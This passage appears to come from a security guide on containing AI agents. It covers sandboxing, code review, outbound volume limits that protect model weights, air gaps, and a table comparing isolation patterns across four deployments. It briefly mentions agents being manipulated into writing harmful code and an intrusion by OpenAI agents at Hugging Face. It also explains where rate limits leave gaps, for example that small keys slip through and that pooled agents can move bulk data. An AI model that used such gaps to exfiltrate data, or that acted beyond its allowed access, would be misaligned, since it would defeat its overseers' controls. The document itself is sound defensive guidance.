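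The finished code is the most important route left open. It leaves the virtual machine by design and may later run on computers that have internet access and customer data. It could contain a harmful package that passed the first check or harmful code written by a manipulated agent, so the company needs to review it before using it. Anthropic requires extra review for some changes to its most sensitive code, and uses Claude to help with routine ones. A model can read far more code than a person, but it shouldn't be the only reviewer of another model's work.

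The company also has to consider where the model runs. If it runs on another company's servers, the virtual machine needs a connection to them, and the agent sends source code over that connection. Zhou and Zhang treat this as a disclosure that needs its own permission. Running a model in-house avoids the disclosure but requires expensive hardware.

Lighter isolation may be enough for ordinary programming. Claude Code's sandbox lets the agent change files only in the project folder and blocks network access unless the user allows it, according to InfoQ. It is easy to install because it uses features of the developer's own operating system. It is a weaker barrier than a separate virtual machine, so it is reasonable for a released model doing normal work but a poor choice for testing a model told to break into systems.

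Keeping the collection useful takes steady work. If the company uses 300 packages, each updated once a month, and each update takes 15 minutes to check, staff spend 75 hours a month on checks. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* likewise describes sandboxing as safe but "high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability. With monthly imports, a security fix waits about 15 days on average, so the company needs a faster route for urgent fixes. That route should still include a check of where the package came from, since an attacker could pass off a harmful update as an urgent fix.

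### Limits on outgoing volume

An organisation can also limit how much data leaves, whatever the data contains. Anthropic introduced such limits, which it calls egress bandwidth controls, to protect its model weights. In May 2025 it described them as preliminary and more experimental than its other new controls. By February 2026 they were on its list of notable security controls, which gives the size of the weights as several terabytes.

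The method works because a large file takes a long time to send through a slow connection:

time = size / rate

One terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so sending it at 1 megabit per second takes about 93 days. Sending a 256-bit encryption key at the same rate takes about a quarter of a millisecond.

| What leaves | Size | Time at 1 megabit per second |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption key | 256 bits | 0.26 milliseconds |
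| Patient's record | 100 kilobytes | 0.8 seconds |
| Company's source code | 1 gigabyte | 2.2 hours |
| Model weights | 1 terabyte | 93 days |

Like a guard's tight formats, volume limits protect large secrets but not small ones. A limit of 1 megabit per second lets out about 40 pages of plain text every second, which is plenty for a small service that returns written answers but also enough to leak a great many patient records. Lowering the limit a thousandfold would still let a 256-bit key out in about a quarter of a second. Holding the key back for a day would take a limit of 256 bits a day, which would allow hardly any useful work.

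A rate limit only slows theft, so somebody still has to notice it. The most data that can leave before anyone responds is the rate multiplied by the response time. OpenAI needed eight days to detect its agents' intrusion at Hugging Face. At 1 megabit per second, about 86 gigabytes could leave in that time, or roughly 9% of a terabyte. If nobody noticed for a year, as happened at the CIA, nearly four terabytes could leave.

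The limit also has to apply to the combined traffic crossing the boundary. Fifty agents working together, each sending 1 megabit per second, can move a terabyte in less than two days.

Anthropic reports that setting the limits also forced it to find out how data was leaving its internal systems, which improved its ability to detect and respond to problems. An organisation could gain much of this benefit by measuring its outgoing traffic before it sets any limit. If staff know that an agent normally sends 10 megabytes a day, they can easily notice when it suddenly sends a gigabyte.

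Anthropic uses volume limits but wrote in 2025 that it might eventually have to keep model weights on air-gapped networks. According to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, the company doubted in May 2026 that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype isolated environments, mainly to measure how much they would slow its work, and planned to run some finished models in isolation soon. It had put less effort into the corresponding physical security. These plans suggest that stronger isolation is becoming more practical for AI developers, but the roadmap gives no figure for the lost productivity.

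For the four deployments, a volume limit is most useful as an alarm against bulk copying. It could help the hospital notice an attempt to export its whole archive. It would do little for the power plant, because an attacker needs only a short command to damage a pump, and that command travels inward.

### The patterns side by side

An organisation may later want an agent to do more than its boundary was built to allow. For example, the power plant might decide to let its agent adjust pumps directly. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that approval of the risks in one cross-domain solution does not automatically extend to another, and that adding a new use can weaken the original design. The plant would need an inbound path for commands, so it would have to assess the whole arrangement again.

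The table shows the main pattern for each deployment in bold, along with how the other patterns would help or get in the way.

| Pattern | Plant adviser | Classified analyst | Replies to patients | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air gap with hand-carried files | Readings arrive late | Works, but news arrives late | Too slow for most replies | Works if staff carry packages in |
| Outward diode | **Lets readings out and keeps commands from coming in** | Lets secrets out and blocks the news | Blocks questions | Blocks packages |
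| Inward diode | Blocks readings and exposes the machinery | **Lets news in and keeps secrets from going out** | Blocks replies | Can deliver approved packages |
| Guard with fixed formats | Can check which readings leave | Can pass requests for missing sources | **Passes standard replies** | Fits poorly, because code is too varied |
| Human release or approval | **Engineers make all changes** | Needed for reports that leave | **Needed for free text** | Needed for finished code |
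| Approved copies imported in advance | Useful for model updates | Useful for model updates | Useful for model updates | **Supplies packages without a live connection** |
| Labels on the agent's context | Little benefit if the agent can only advise | Keep public text away from secret files | Help keep patients' records apart | Help keep keys and private code from leaving |
| Limit on outgoing volume | Little protection for the machinery | Useful only on the path for outgoing reports | Slows copying of the archive, but not of one record | Gives staff a few hours to notice theft of the code |
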